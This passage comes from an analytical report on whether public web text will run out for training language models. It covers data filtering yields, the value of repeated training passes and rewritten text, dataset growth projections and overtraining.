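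Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026) describe the most recent of these pipelines in *FLUX*. Their company, BluBridge, developed the filter and tested it on a crawl from the end of 2025. Earlier filters often rejected a whole page because of a few bad lines. FLUX removes only those lines, then accepts the page if either of two classifiers rates it highly. It kept 50 billion tokens of the crawl, compared with 40 billion for the DCLM method. A model with 3 billion parameters averaged 51.9 per cent on nine tests when trained on FLUX text and 50.5 per cent when trained on DCLM text.

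A filter can therefore keep more text and still produce a better model, so earlier developers threw away some good text. But the 25 per cent gain is small compared with Epoch's fourfold range. One of the two classifiers selects pages that resemble practice questions for the nine tests, so some of the improvement may not carry over to other uses.

| Dataset | Starting text | Kept | Share | Change in average test score |
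|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb | English text from Common Crawl | 5 trillion tokens | 25% | 52.7 to 56.2 |
| FineWeb | 36 trillion tokens after basic filters | 15 trillion | 42% | Rose at every step |
| FineWeb-Edu | 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb | 1.3 trillion | 9% | MMLU alone, 33 to 37 |
| DCLM | 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered | 3.8 trillion | 1.6% | 27.5 to 30.2, last step only |
| FLUX | 192 billion tokens after rules and deduplication | 50 billion | 26% | 45.5 to 48.2, last step only |

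The scores in the last column come from different tests and cannot be compared across rows. The shares are not directly comparable either, because each team starts its count at a different stage.

Deduplication makes the counts even harder to interpret. FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens include pages that recur across snapshots. When Penedo and colleagues (2024) removed copies across all 96 snapshots, only 4 trillion of the 36 trillion tokens remained. To their surprise, models trained on this smaller set were hardly better than models trained with the duplicates left in. To explain this, they examined a snapshot from 2013 and found that text with no copy in any later crawl contained more adverts, keyword lists and badly formatted pages than text that had one. Pages that stay online for years tend to be better than pages that vanish, so the higher quality of a collection that repeats them makes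 up for its lower variety. For a forecast that counts distinct tokens, however, 4 trillion is closer to the relevant number.

Even the raw count depends on the software that extracts text from a page. Gowtham and colleagues got 280 billion tokens from 10,000 files with the extractor they adopted, and 137 billion from the same files with a stricter one, Trafilatura. The model trained on Trafilatura's text performed better.

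### The 1.6 per cent of DCLM

Li and colleagues kept 3.8 trillion of 240 trillion tokens, or 1.6 per cent, far below the 10 per cent at the bottom of Epoch's range. At that rate, the indexed web would contain only 8 trillion tokens of good text. That is less than the 2022 estimate and about half of what Meta had already used for Llama 3, so 1.6 per cent cannot be the usable share of the web for developers in general.

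It is so low because the 240 trillion tokens include much text that Epoch's percentage already leaves out. The total is almost twice Epoch's figure for all of Common Crawl, most likely because the archive captures many pages repeatedly and Li and colleagues counted each capture. It also includes every language, although the final collection is in English. According to *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a collection in other languages, only about 40 per cent of the documents in Common Crawl pass the English filter. The English share can be lower when measured in tokens, and was 19 per cent in the files that Gowtham and colleagues examined.

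A fairer comparison starts with the text left after rule-based filtering and deduplication. Li and colleagues ran a classifier on that text and kept the top 10 per cent of documents. They had trained the classifier to recognise text resembling instructions for chatbots and popular explanations from a Reddit forum. The share of tokens kept may be higher, since Gowtham and colleagues kept about a quarter of the text at this stage when they reran the method on recent crawls.

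Epoch's percentage applies to text that has been deduplicated but not yet filtered by the rules. If the rules remove half, as they did for RefinedWeb, the DCLM standard keeps between 5 and 13 per cent of deduplicated text. The indexed web would then hold 25 to 66 trillion tokens of good text, compared with about 100 trillion if Epoch's share were 20 per cent. In the worst case, the supply would be a quarter as large and would run out less than two years sooner, because datasets more than double in size each year.

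The calculation also assumes that the indexed web has no duplicates. In RefinedWeb, deduplication halved the text that remained after filtering. If indexed pages contain as much duplication, all of these estimates should be halved again.

### Why the cut-off depends on compute

A strict filter suits a developer who has far more text than the training run can use. Li and colleagues found that models with 7 billion parameters did best when the classifier kept the top 10 per cent of documents. Keeping 15 per cent lowered the average score from 41.0 to 39.8, and keeping 20 per cent lowered it to 38.7. Each model was trained on only 138 billion tokens, drawn from a pool of 7.85 trillion. At DCLM's overall yield of 1.6 per cent, a pool of that size leaves about 124 billion tokens after filtering, nearly enough to train one of these models without repeating text.

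The experiments covered five scales, and the filters that did better at small scale usually also did better at 7 billion parameters. But at every scale the pool contained 57 times as many tokens as the model would read. The results show that filters usually keep their ranking when text is equally abundant, but no experiment covered scarce text.

Large developers cannot have that much text to choose from. Training on 15 trillion tokens, the size of Llama 3's dataset, would require a pool of about 860 trillion to keep the same proportion, which is more than Epoch's median estimate for the indexed web. They therefore have to accept poorer text, train on the good text repeatedly, or have a model rewrite poor pages into better ones.

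The loss formula from the Chinchilla experiments can be used to roughly estimate the tradeoff between the quantity and quality of text. With the corrected constants, the penalty for finite text is 0.077 for 1.3 trillion tokens, the size of FineWeb-Edu, and 0.046 for the 5.4 trillion that the looser cut-off keeps. For a run large enough to use all 5.4 trillion, the looser cut-off is worthwhile if the poorer text raises the loss by less than the difference, 0.031. Training on the strict collection four times would remove most of that benefit, because, as Villalobos and colleagues note, models can make several passes over the same text without significant harm. For a run that uses only 350 billion tokens, both collections are more than large enough, so the stricter one is the better choice.

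Penedo and colleagues (2023) found the same trade-off when they ran their filters over C4, which other researchers had already filtered in a different way. The resulting text was perhaps slightly better than RefinedWeb, but too little survived to supply the 3 to 6 trillion tokens they wanted, so they suggested using it for shorter training runs. Penedo and colleagues (2024) also warn that overly strict filtering can leave too little text to train a general model.

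Epoch uses the same range for the share of text good enough to train on, however much compute a developer has. But the exhaustion date concerns the largest training run of its time, and that run's developer would have the most reason to accept mediocre pages. This favours the upper part of the range, although each extra token from those pages would teach the model less. There is little direct evidence, because Li and colleagues trained no model above 7 billion parameters and Gowtham and colleagues none above 3 billion.

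## Getting more out of the same text

Instead of turning to worse pages, a developer that runs short of good ones can get more out of those it has by training on them several times, having a model rewrite them, or finding training methods that need less text. Epoch's estimate of the effective stock accounts only for repeated training.

### What a second pass is worth

Most early large language models read their training text once, and some researchers advised against repeating it. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) tested how much worse models perform when they train on repeated text instead of new text. They trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on parts of the web collection C4, some for as many as 1,500 passes.

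One set of runs used the same computing budget but different amounts of distinct text, so models with less text made more passes over it. A model with 8.7 billion parameters finished with a loss only 0.5 per cent higher after four passes over 44 billion tokens than after one pass over 178 billion. A smaller model's scores on 19 language tasks also held steady up to about four passes and then began to fall.

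To turn these results into a formula, they assumed that each pass teaches a fixed fraction of what the pass before it taught. If the fraction is three quarters, five passes are worth 1 + 0.75 + 0.56 + 0.42 + 0.32, or about 3 passes over new text. With U for the number of distinct tokens and R for the number of extra passes after the first, a smooth version of this sum is

D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*)).

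D′ is the effective data, measured in the same unit as the effective stock. R\* is a constant found by fitting the formula to the training runs. When R is much smaller than R\*, repeated text is worth almost as much as new text. As R grows, D′ approaches a ceiling of U × (1 + R\*).

Muennighoff and colleagues' preferred fit gave R\* = 15.4, so each pass is worth about 6 per cent less than the one before. In that fit, surplus parameters also lose value when a model is too large for its text. A simpler version, in which only repeated text loses value, gave R\* = 2.9. It explains 74 per cent of the variation in loss across the runs, compared with 78 per cent for the preferred fit. The table shows how much several passes are worth under each constant, in multiples of the distinct text.

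| Passes | Worth if R\* = 15.4 | Worth if R\* = 2.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| 8 | 6.6 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.6 | 3.9 |
| No limit | 16.4 | 3.9 |

Villalobos and colleagues used this study to estimate a maximum gain of between 3 and 15 times. Those figures match the two constants, although the formula's maximum gains are one higher because they include the first pass. The forecasters then cut the upper figure from 15 to 5, because a gain of 15 would take too many passes to be efficient and developers typically make between one and four. With R\* = 15.4, a fivefold gain takes between five and six passes, and a fifteenfold gain takes about 38. With R\* = 2.9, a fivefold gain is impossible.

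Muennighoff and colleagues also tried replacing some of the text with Python code. Models trained on half code and half text did as well on the language tasks as models trained on text alone. They suggested doubling the data with code and making four passes over the mixture, which would give eight times as many useful tokens as the text alone. This can help a modest-sized training run, but there is far too little code to double the web's stock of good text. Epoch's highest 2022 estimate for GitHub, 4.2 trillion words, is about 5 trillion tokens, or a twentieth of the 100 trillion good tokens on the indexed web.

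### When repetition does harm

In the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues, an extra pass over the same text can fail to help a model but never makes it worse. In some of their runs, however, loss fell and then rose again during training, and they left those runs out of the fit. The rise is a sign of overfitting, in which a model memorises particular passages at the expense of learning patterns that carry over to new text.

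In the same month, Xue, Fu and colleagues (2023) reported in *To Repeat or Not To Repeat* that larger models overfit more easily. They trained models of Google's T5 design on C4, using 34 billion tokens once, 537 million tokens 64 times, or 134 million tokens 256 times, which kept the amount of computing the same. Their largest model did worse on the smallest pool than a smaller model did on a pool four times the size. Replacing C4 with Wikipedia did not reduce the harm from repetition. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did reduce it, but needed careful tuning in larger models.

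Repeating text 256 times is far from normal practice, so these runs do not contradict the finding that four passes are nearly harmless. They suggest, however, that how many times a model can train on the same text without much harm depends on its size, a factor the constant R\* leaves out.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, built this into the loss formula. They counted every repeated token at full value and added a penalty for overfitting:

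L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U.

The new term grows with the number of extra passes and the number of parameters per distinct token, and P is a fitted constant. With enough computing, the best choice under the formula is a larger model and fewer passes, whereas Muennighoff and colleagues recommended putting most extra computing into more passes.

Lovelace and colleagues tested the two formulas by training a model with each, using 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP. The older formula gave a model with 950 million parameters trained for seven passes, which reached a perplexity of 19.3 on unseen text (lower is better). Their own formula gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, and that model reached 17.7. They also found that stronger weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero and so discourages memorising, cut the penalty by about 70 per cent.

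*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) explains why some studies find that larger models tolerate less repetition and others don't. When models of different sizes trained on the same billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When the text grew in proportion to the model, the best number stayed near four on web pages at every size from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. A forecast needs both results because developers can enlarge text and model together only until they exhaust the stock. Until then, the value of each pass should hold steady. After that, every increase in model size reduces the number of useful passes.

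Chai and Xiong also measured the value of repeated tokens directly, by finding how much new text would have given the same loss. A token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a new one. The average value of all repeated tokens fell to one half after about

2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

passes, where D/N is the number of training tokens per parameter, including repeats. This gives about five passes at the compute-optimal 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300.

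If each repeat counts half as much as the first pass, five passes over a text are equivalent to one pass over three times as much new text, and ten passes to 5.5 times as much. So for the compute-optimal models that Epoch's forecast assumes, these measurements support the lower end of the 3-to-5 range for the multiplier. Raising the multiplier from 3 to 5 adds 0.22 orders of magnitude, or about seven months of dataset growth at 0.38 orders of magnitude a year.

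The models behind this estimate had at most 361 million parameters, and researchers disagree about how to extend such results to larger models. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, used models of up to 600 million parameters to fit a version of the effective-data formula in which R\* shrinks as models grow and as text per parameter increases. The largest model at the projected exhaustion date would have about 20 trillion parameters and perhaps five distinct good tokens for each. Under their constants, all repeats together would add only about a tenth to the value of the first pass for such a model. The effective stock at that date would then be near 110 trillion tokens instead of 400 trillion, and developers would reach it about a year and a half sooner.

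That extrapolation covers a factor of more than 30,000 in model size. Two other studies also contradict its account of text per parameter. Chai and Xiong found that repeats were worth more when a model had more tokens per parameter, and that model size mattered little once they held that ratio fixed. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, also fitted an R\* that rises with text per parameter. Chai and Xiong attribute the disagreement to Qin and colleagues working backwards from a fitted formula, which turns small errors in loss into large errors in the value of a token. Chai and Xiong's evidence is better because they take the value from measured losses, but nobody has tested their method on a model of frontier size.

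The gain also depends on the order of the repeats and the kind of text. Chai and Xiong found that repeating each portion of the text several times in a row raised loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with going through the whole collection before repeating any of it. Repeating code also did more harm than repeating prose. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that repeated mathematics could largely replace new mathematics, but heavily repeated Wikipedia text could not replace new Wikipedia text. Epoch applies one multiplier to all kinds of text, which is reasonable for an average, but the effective stock of a particular kind may be much smaller or larger than that multiplier implies.

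### Fixed text and free computing

Most of these studies examine how to use a limited amount of computing. If computing keeps growing after text runs out, a developer may care more about how good a model it can train on a fixed collection of text, however much computing that takes. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem with 200 million tokens of web text.

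Kim and colleagues first tuned only the number of training passes for each model size, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. When they also tuned the weight decay, the best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the standard one, and loss kept falling as the models grew.

Kim and colleagues did better still by training several models separately on the same text and averaging their predictions. Models that start from different random parameters learn somewhat different patterns, so the average predicts better than any one of them. Averaging three models with 300 million parameters each gave a lower loss than the estimated minimum for a single model of any size. They estimated that with larger models, and more of them, they could reach a loss that the ordinary method would need 5.17 times as much text to match.

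This figure excludes the gain from repetition, because the ordinary method also repeated its text. It assumes unlimited computing, though, and comes from a collection half a million times smaller than the good text on the indexed web. Kim and colleagues extrapolated from several larger collections and expect the gain to persist. They also trained a single small model to imitate the average of eight models, and it kept 83 per cent of the benefit of averaging, so users need not run all eight.

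The gain was larger when they continued training an existing model on mathematics. An average of models trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens outperformed one trained in the usual way on all 73 billion, which they report as a 17.5-fold saving in data. Specialized collections like this are much smaller than the web, so the extra computing is more practical.

The computing needed is a serious obstacle for the largest runs. With 100 million distinct tokens, Muennighoff and colleagues got their lowest loss by using 20 to 60 times as many parameters and passes as a compute-optimal single-pass run, which took around 7,000 times as much computing. A developer already spending most of its budget on one run can't come close to that increase.

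Another approach is to change the training task. A diffusion language model learns to restore corrupted text, such as text with some of its tokens hidden. Because the corruption differs on every pass, the model gets a new task from the same page. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reports that with many passes over a fixed collection of text, diffusion models reduced their loss by 67 per cent and ordinary next-token models by 48 per cent.

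Huang and colleagues point out two weaknesses in that comparison. On 100 million distinct tokens, the diffusion models needed 500 passes to reach their best loss, while the ordinary models needed 50, and the researchers did not tune the ordinary models' settings for each run. The finding is therefore weak evidence about runs limited to five passes. Some of the benefit may be possible without changing the model's design. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes adding similar corruption to the training text of ordinary next-token models.

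### Rewriting pages with a model

A developer can also have a language model rewrite each page, for example as a list of questions and answers. The new model then trains on the same content in different words, which should be harder to memorise than repeated sentences. Rewriting can also put the content into a form closer to the way people will use the finished model.

Qin and colleagues summarise earlier results that look impressive. In *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), Maini and colleagues found that rewriting web pages into structured styles made training about three times faster. Kang and colleagues (2025) found that training was 5 to 10 times faster when about 30 per cent of the text was rewritten. In *BeyondWeb* (2025), the company DatologyAI extended the method to collections of trillions of tokens.

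A speed-up measures how much less training a model needs to reach a given result. It doesn't measure how much new human text rewriting can replace, because rewritten pages can also speed up training for a developer who already has plenty of text. To measure replacement, Qin and colleagues kept the original text fixed and measured how many new tokens a rewritten token was worth.

Their rewriter, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, produced up to 16 versions of each document in four styles: questions, mathematics, lists of frequently asked questions, and tables. They trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on the originals and rewrites together, and compared them with models trained on repeated originals. The table gives the greatest possible gain from each method, calculated from their fitted constants at 20 distinct tokens per parameter. A value of 4 means that unlimited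 repeats or rewrites add the equivalent of four times the original text.

| Parameters | Repeating | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| 94 million | 8.5 | 8 |
| 600 million | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| 7 billion | 1.5 | 0.03 |

The last row is an extrapolation, and Qin and colleagues conclude from their extrapolation that rewriting becomes ineffective at 7 billion parameters and above. They also found that a model's loss predicted its benchmark scores equally well whether the model had trained on repeated or rewritten text. Rewriting therefore gave no advantage on those benchmarks beyond what the loss already showed.

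This is the most direct evidence on how much text can be saved by rewriting it, and it is discouraging for large models. But it covers only one small rewriter and a few styles. A stronger rewriter might add explanations or connections that are missing from the page, which the experiment could not measure. The calculation also leaves out the rewriter's own computing, so it understates how much computing the method needs.

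Qin and colleagues started from a ready-made training collection, so they did not test whether a rewriter can make good text from pages that filters reject. Epoch counts 10 to 40 per cent of the indexed web as good enough to train on, so converting all the rest would multiply the usable amount by between 2.5 and 10. The real gain would be much smaller, because a page of adverts or keywords contains little for a rewriter to preserve.

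Rewriting may also lose rare knowledge. A rewritten page can contain only facts supplied by the original page or the rewriter, and a rewriter that turns an article into a table may drop details that don't fit. This would hardly change the average loss, because a fact that appears on one page in a million has almost no effect on it. Villalobos and colleagues cite research in which models trained repeatedly on the output of other models became less varied and less realistic. Mixing in human text reduces the problem, so developers who rewrite pages have good reason to keep the originals.

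Rewriting can also introduce errors that the new model then trains on, such as a changed date or a misread sentence, and making many versions of each page creates more chances for them. In mathematics and programming, software can check the answer and discard bad output. Villalobos and colleagues thought it much less clear that machine-written text would be as useful in areas where output is hard to check, which include most prose on the web.

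### Computing saved and text saved

Villalobos and colleagues suggested that yearly improvements in training methods might make up for the exhaustion of the stock of public text. They cited an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 2.5 a year (0.4 orders of magnitude, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.1 to 0.8). They said they didn't know how much of this came from using less text.

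The uncertainty follows from the formula C ≈ 6ND. Suppose a developer matches last year's model with 2.5 times less computing. It might have trained a model of the same size on 2.5 times fewer tokens, so the whole saving is in text. It might have made both the model and its training text 1.6 times smaller, so text accounts for half of the saving, or 0.2 orders of magnitude. Or it might have found a way to do the arithmetic for each token with less computing and left the amount of text unchanged. The estimate of total progress is the same in all three cases.

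Some methods that save computing increase the need for text. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters on each token, so a developer can add parameters without adding much computing. Xue and colleagues found that when text was scarce, such a model overfitted more than an ordinary one that had half the parameters and used about the same computing.

Huang and colleagues measured the two savings separately, which is rare. An ordinary model processes each token through a stack of layers. Their method, latent feedback, adds the top layer's output for one token to the input for the next. This increases the computing per training token by about a fifth, but the model learns more from each token.

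Researchers trained models with and without latent feedback, at sizes from 60 million to 778 million parameters, and varied the amount of distinct text and the number of passes. At best, latent feedback saved 48 per cent of the computing or 47 per cent of the distinct text. But it could also save text while using more computing. With 271 million parameters, 12.5 distinct tokens per parameter and two passes, it needed about 12 per cent less text for the same loss. At the same text per parameter and a budget of two ordinary passes, it needed about 8 per cent more computing.

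Both savings apply only if the developer can't change the size of the model. If it can, an ordinary model a fifth or a quarter larger takes the same compute to train on the same text and reaches a slightly lower loss. Latent feedback is mainly useful to a developer who wants a model that takes little compute to run.

### A single gain and a yearly gain

Most of the savings in these studies happen once. A developer who moves from one pass to five multiplies the effective stock by about three, but can't do so again the next year. Gains every year would need a steady supply of new methods, each adding to the savings from earlier ones.

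Because datasets grow by a constant factor each year, a one-time saving in text delays exhaustion by only a fixed period. Epoch's effective stock at the projected exhaustion date is about 400 trillion tokens, 27 times the 15 trillion on which Meta trained Llama 3. That gap is 1.43 orders of magnitude, and datasets growing by 0.38 orders of magnitude a year would close it in 3.8 years. Halving the need for text once would widen the gap by 0.30 and delay exhaustion by about ten months. The 5.17-fold saving that Kim and colleagues estimated would delay it by less than two years, even if it carried over in full to the largest runs. Repetition adds no further delay, because the 400 trillion already includes its gain.

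The gap between the text used in training and the stock of public text closes more slowly if the text needed for a given result falls every year. If it falls by 0.1 orders of magnitude (21 per cent) a year, the gap closes by 0.28 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.38. If it falls by 0.2 (37 per cent), the gap closes by 0.18. This assumes the stock stays at 400 trillion tokens.

| Yearly fall in text needed | Rate at which the gap closes | Years until it closes | Extra delay if the stock doubles once |
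|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 3.8 | 0.8 years |
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 5.1 | 1.1 years |
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 7.9 | 1.7 years |
| 0.38 | 0 | Never | None needed |

As the last row shows, algorithmic progress of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year could cancel the growth of datasets only if almost all of it reduced the amount of text needed for training. If half of it did, the gap would close in about eight years.

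Even those delays depend on what developers do with the savings. The growth rate of 0.38 comes from datasets built between 2010 and 2024, while training methods were also improving. Developers used any savings to get better models and kept enlarging their datasets. The trend therefore already includes yearly savings at the old rate, and subtracting them would count them twice. Only faster savings than before, or a decision to train on less text than the trend implies, would bring the longer delays.

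Developers have shown little sign of making that decision. Huang and colleagues collected data on 257 models whose developers disclosed both parameter and training token counts. Among ordinary models with 1 to 10 billion parameters, the median had trained on 1,040 tokens per parameter, counting repeats, or 52 times Chinchilla's ratio. For those with 10 to 100 billion parameters, the median was 210.

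## Projecting how much text training runs will want

How long the effective stock lasts depends on how fast the largest datasets grow. Epoch's forecasters project that growth in two ways. They extrapolate from the sizes of past datasets, and they calculate how much text would make the best use of the computing power that developers will probably have.

### Extending the record of past datasets

For their 2022 paper, Villalobos and colleagues took the growth rate from an existing database of more than 200 training sets. Language datasets had doubled in size every 15.8 months (interval 11.2 to 20.9 months), which is about 1.7 times a year, or 0.23 orders of magnitude. They applied this rate to the largest dataset of the time, which held about 2 trillion words.

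The 2024 revision used a steeper rate. Villalobos and colleagues fitted a line to about 80 language models and found that datasets had grown by 0.38 orders of magnitude a year (interval 0.27 to 0.48), or 2.4 times. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, gives 2.7 times a year. An Epoch AI web page that lists models up to August 2025 gives 3.7 times.

Because these rates compound, small differences between them grow over time. The table applies each rate for four years to the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3, which Meta released in April 2024.

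| Source of the rate | Growth a year | Doubling time | 15 trillion tokens become |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 paper | 1.7 times | 15.8 months | 120 trillion |
| 2024 paper, low end | 1.9 times | 13 months | 180 trillion |
| 2024 paper, central | 2.4 times | 9.5 months | 500 trillion |
| *AI in 2030* | 2.7 times | 8.4 months | 800 trillion |
| 2024 paper, high end | 3.0 times | 7.5 months | 1,250 trillion |
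| Epoch web page | 3.7 times | 6.4 months | 2,800 trillion |

All these rates are estimated from past models. The 2024 paper used a linear regression, plotting each model as a point with its publication date on the horizontal axis and the logarithm of its dataset size on the vertical axis. Growth by a constant factor is a straight line on this chart. The regression finds the line that minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points, and the slope of that line gives the growth rate. The interval around the slope reflects how widely the points scatter, but not the choice of models, which can matter more.

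The models listed on the Epoch web page show how much the estimated growth rate depends on the starting model. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, on 16 trillion tokens. A line from GPT-3 in 2020 to that model shows datasets growing 2.5 times a year. Starting the line at GPT-1, which OpenAI trained on about a billion words in 2018, gives 4.8 times a year. Starting it at a translation system that Google trained on 390 billion words in 2016 gives only 1.6 times a year. A regression is steadier because it uses every model, but a cluster of unusual models at either end still tilts it.

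Between 2015 and 2020, academic researchers published more than twenty of the listed models using datasets of only one or two million words. They were testing new designs on small standard collections and didn't need more text. Almost no entries after 2020 are that small. Including the small models lowers the early part of the line and makes the slope steeper, even if the leading companies' datasets grew no faster. The largest entry is 150 trillion, for gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. A smaller model released the same day has an entry of 23 trillion, and the next largest dataset on the list is 36 trillion.

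Epoch's rules for including models also affect the slope. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, a model now counts as notable if it meets any of these conditions: a record result, many citations, more than a million users a month, historical importance, or a training cost above a million dollars. Many recent language models qualify by cost, but hardly any from the early 2010s could have. Expensive models tend to have large datasets, so the cost rule probably steepens the line too.

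The fitted period also includes a one-time jump in dataset size. The Chinchilla result of 2022 implied that Gopher should have been trained on nearly five times as much text with the same compute. Datasets caught up within a couple of years, and the regression includes that growth in the long-run trend.

### Deriving the text from the compute

The second method avoids the history of datasets altogether. It uses the formula that follows from the Chinchilla rule,

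D = √(20C/6),

where D is the number of tokens, C the training compute in FLOP, 20 the compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter, and 6 the number of operations for each parameter and token.

The largest runs known in 2024 used around 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Multiplying by 20 and dividing by 6 gives 1.67 × 10^26, and the square root of that is 1.29 × 10^13, or about 13 trillion tokens. The corresponding model would have about 645 billion parameters. Thirteen trillion is close to the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3, but the match is partly a coincidence. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 took only about 6 × 10^24 FLOP by the same arithmetic, and for that much compute the formula gives less than 5 trillion tokens.

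The forecasters need only a projection of C to project D. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year since 2010 and expects this to continue until 2030, when the largest run would use about 10^29 FLOP. Compute-optimal dataset size grows with the square root of compute, so it would grow by a factor of 2 to 2.2 a year and reach about 580 trillion tokens in 2030. That is 0.30 to 0.35 orders of magnitude a year, slightly below the historical 0.38. Over the four years of the table above, 15 trillion tokens would grow to between 240 and 375 trillion at these rates, compared with 500 trillion on the historical trend.

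The 2024 forecast averages the two projections. The historical projection reflects what developers actually did, including choices that no scaling rule would recommend, but Villalobos and colleagues called it naive because it assumes that the trend will last indefinitely. Training on more text requires buying or renting more computing, and both the supply of chips and the money to pay for them are limited. The compute projection accounts for those limits, but it requires a forecast of compute and assumes that developers follow the Chinchilla rule.

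The gap between the projections stays small until about 2030 and then widens, because spending on compute can't keep growing at its present rate. Epoch AI expects the hardware for the largest runs of 2030 to cost about 200 billion dollars, close to 1 per cent of current American GDP. The cost of such clusters has been growing by a factor of 1.9 a year, and four more years at that rate would bring it to 2.6 trillion dollars. Compute growth has to slow before spending reaches that level, and the compute-based projection of text slows with it, while the projection from historical trends keeps growing at the same rate.

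The choice of projection method matters most for distant dates. In the 2022 paper, the historical and compute methods gave dates within half a year of each other for when high-quality text would run out, around 2024. For low-quality text, the historical method gave 2032 and the compute method gave 2040.

### Overtraining

The Chinchilla rule minimises the cost of training a model and ignores the cost of running it. A company with many users pays for both. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, worked out what changes when it counts the two together. They put the cost of training at 6N operations per token, with N the number of parameters, and the cost of running the finished model at 2N per token that it reads or writes. If I is the number of tokens that users will send and receive over the model's lifetime, the total is

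6ND + 2NI.

Model size N affects the compute needed for both training and inference, while the amount of training text D affects only training. A smaller model that trains on more text can therefore reach the same quality with less total compute, and the saving grows as more people use the model.

In one of their cases, a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal model with 30 billion parameters and expects to serve 10 trillion tokens. Sardana and colleagues calculated that a model with 13.6 billion parameters and 2.84 times the text would match it and save 28 per cent of the total compute. They used the faulty 2022 constants of the Chinchilla formula, which Besiroglu and colleagues corrected later that year. With the corrected constants, the argument gets stronger:

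| | 30 billion parameters | 13.6 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 0.6 trillion tokens | 1.85 trillion tokens |
| Compute for training | 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Compute for serving 10 trillion tokens | 6.0 × 10^23 FLOP | 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Total | 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP |

The smaller model needs 3.1 times the text, and the saving is 40 per cent.

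This only works if small models keep learning from text far beyond 20 tokens per parameter. Some researchers had suspected that below a certain size, no amount of text would let a model catch up with a compute-optimal one. To test this, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models, with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, without repeating any text. Loss was still falling at the highest ratios they tried (10,000 for the smallest model and at most 1,000 for the others), but more slowly than the formula predicts when fitted only to runs with ordinary ratios. The best degree of overtraining is therefore probably lower than calculations like the one above suggest.

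Companies do overtrain. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, which is 214 tokens per parameter and about 11 times the compute-optimal ratio. But Meta did not need 11 times the text that a compute-optimal run would have used. If the ratio is k times 20, the formula becomes

D = √(20kC/6),

so at a fixed compute budget the text grows only with the square root of k. The developer also makes the model smaller, and that frees compute for reading more tokens. Overtraining by 5 times takes about 2.2 times the text, and 11 times takes 3.3 times the text.

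How far should a company go? Villalobos and colleagues sketched an answer in an appendix to the 2024 paper. They imagined a company that sells access to a model and chooses its size, its training text and its price to maximise profit,

I × (P − 2N) − 6ND.

P is the price per token, in units of compute, so P − 2N is the profit on each token after paying for the computing that produces it. The company has a fixed compute budget that has to cover both training and use. Demand follows

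I = I₀ × L^(−r) × P^(−h),

where I₀ sets the size of the market and L is the part of the loss that better training can remove, so a lower L means a better model. The exponent r measures how strongly customers respond to quality and h how strongly they respond to price.

The price exponent has the more direct effect on overtraining, because a company gains more from a small, cheap model when customers are more sensitive to price. If the company halves the size and price of its model, customers buy 2^h times as many tokens. At h = 1.1 they buy 2.1 times as many, so their total spending hardly changes. At h = 2 they buy four times as many and spend twice as much.

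Higher values of r also favour overtraining, and r has a floor. In a compute-optimal model L falls roughly as C^(−0.15), so halving it takes about 100 times the compute. If a company is to profit from larger runs, halving L has to multiply demand by at least that much, which requires r to be about 7 or more. The forecasters tried three settings:

| r | h | Best degree of overtraining | Text for 5 × 10^25 FLOP of training |
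|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.1 | About none | 13 trillion tokens |
| 7 | 2 | About 5 times | 29 trillion tokens |
| 10 | 2.4 | About 100 times, rising with compute | 130 trillion tokens |

The last column comes from the formula with k. Villalobos and colleagues did not estimate r and h from sales, so the table gives a range of possibilities, not a forecast. The model also leaves out the cost of collecting text, which would rise as good text became scarce and would discourage extreme ratios. At 100 times overtraining, a language model trains on 2,000 tokens per parameter, twice the most that Sardana and colleagues tested on any model above 150 million parameters. Llama 3's factor of 11 is between the second and third settings, much closer to the second.

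Overtraining by 5 times adds 0.35 orders of magnitude to the text that a run uses, about as much as the historical trend adds in eleven months. This adjustment applies only to the compute-based projection. Adding it to the historical trend would count overtraining twice, because that trend is based partly on Meta's datasets, and Meta went from 29 tokens per parameter in Llama 2 to 214 in Llama 3. A constant degree of overtraining doesn't change the growth rate. Datasets grow faster than the square root of compute only while the degree of overtraining is rising, as it does in the third setting.

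### Compute that uses little human text

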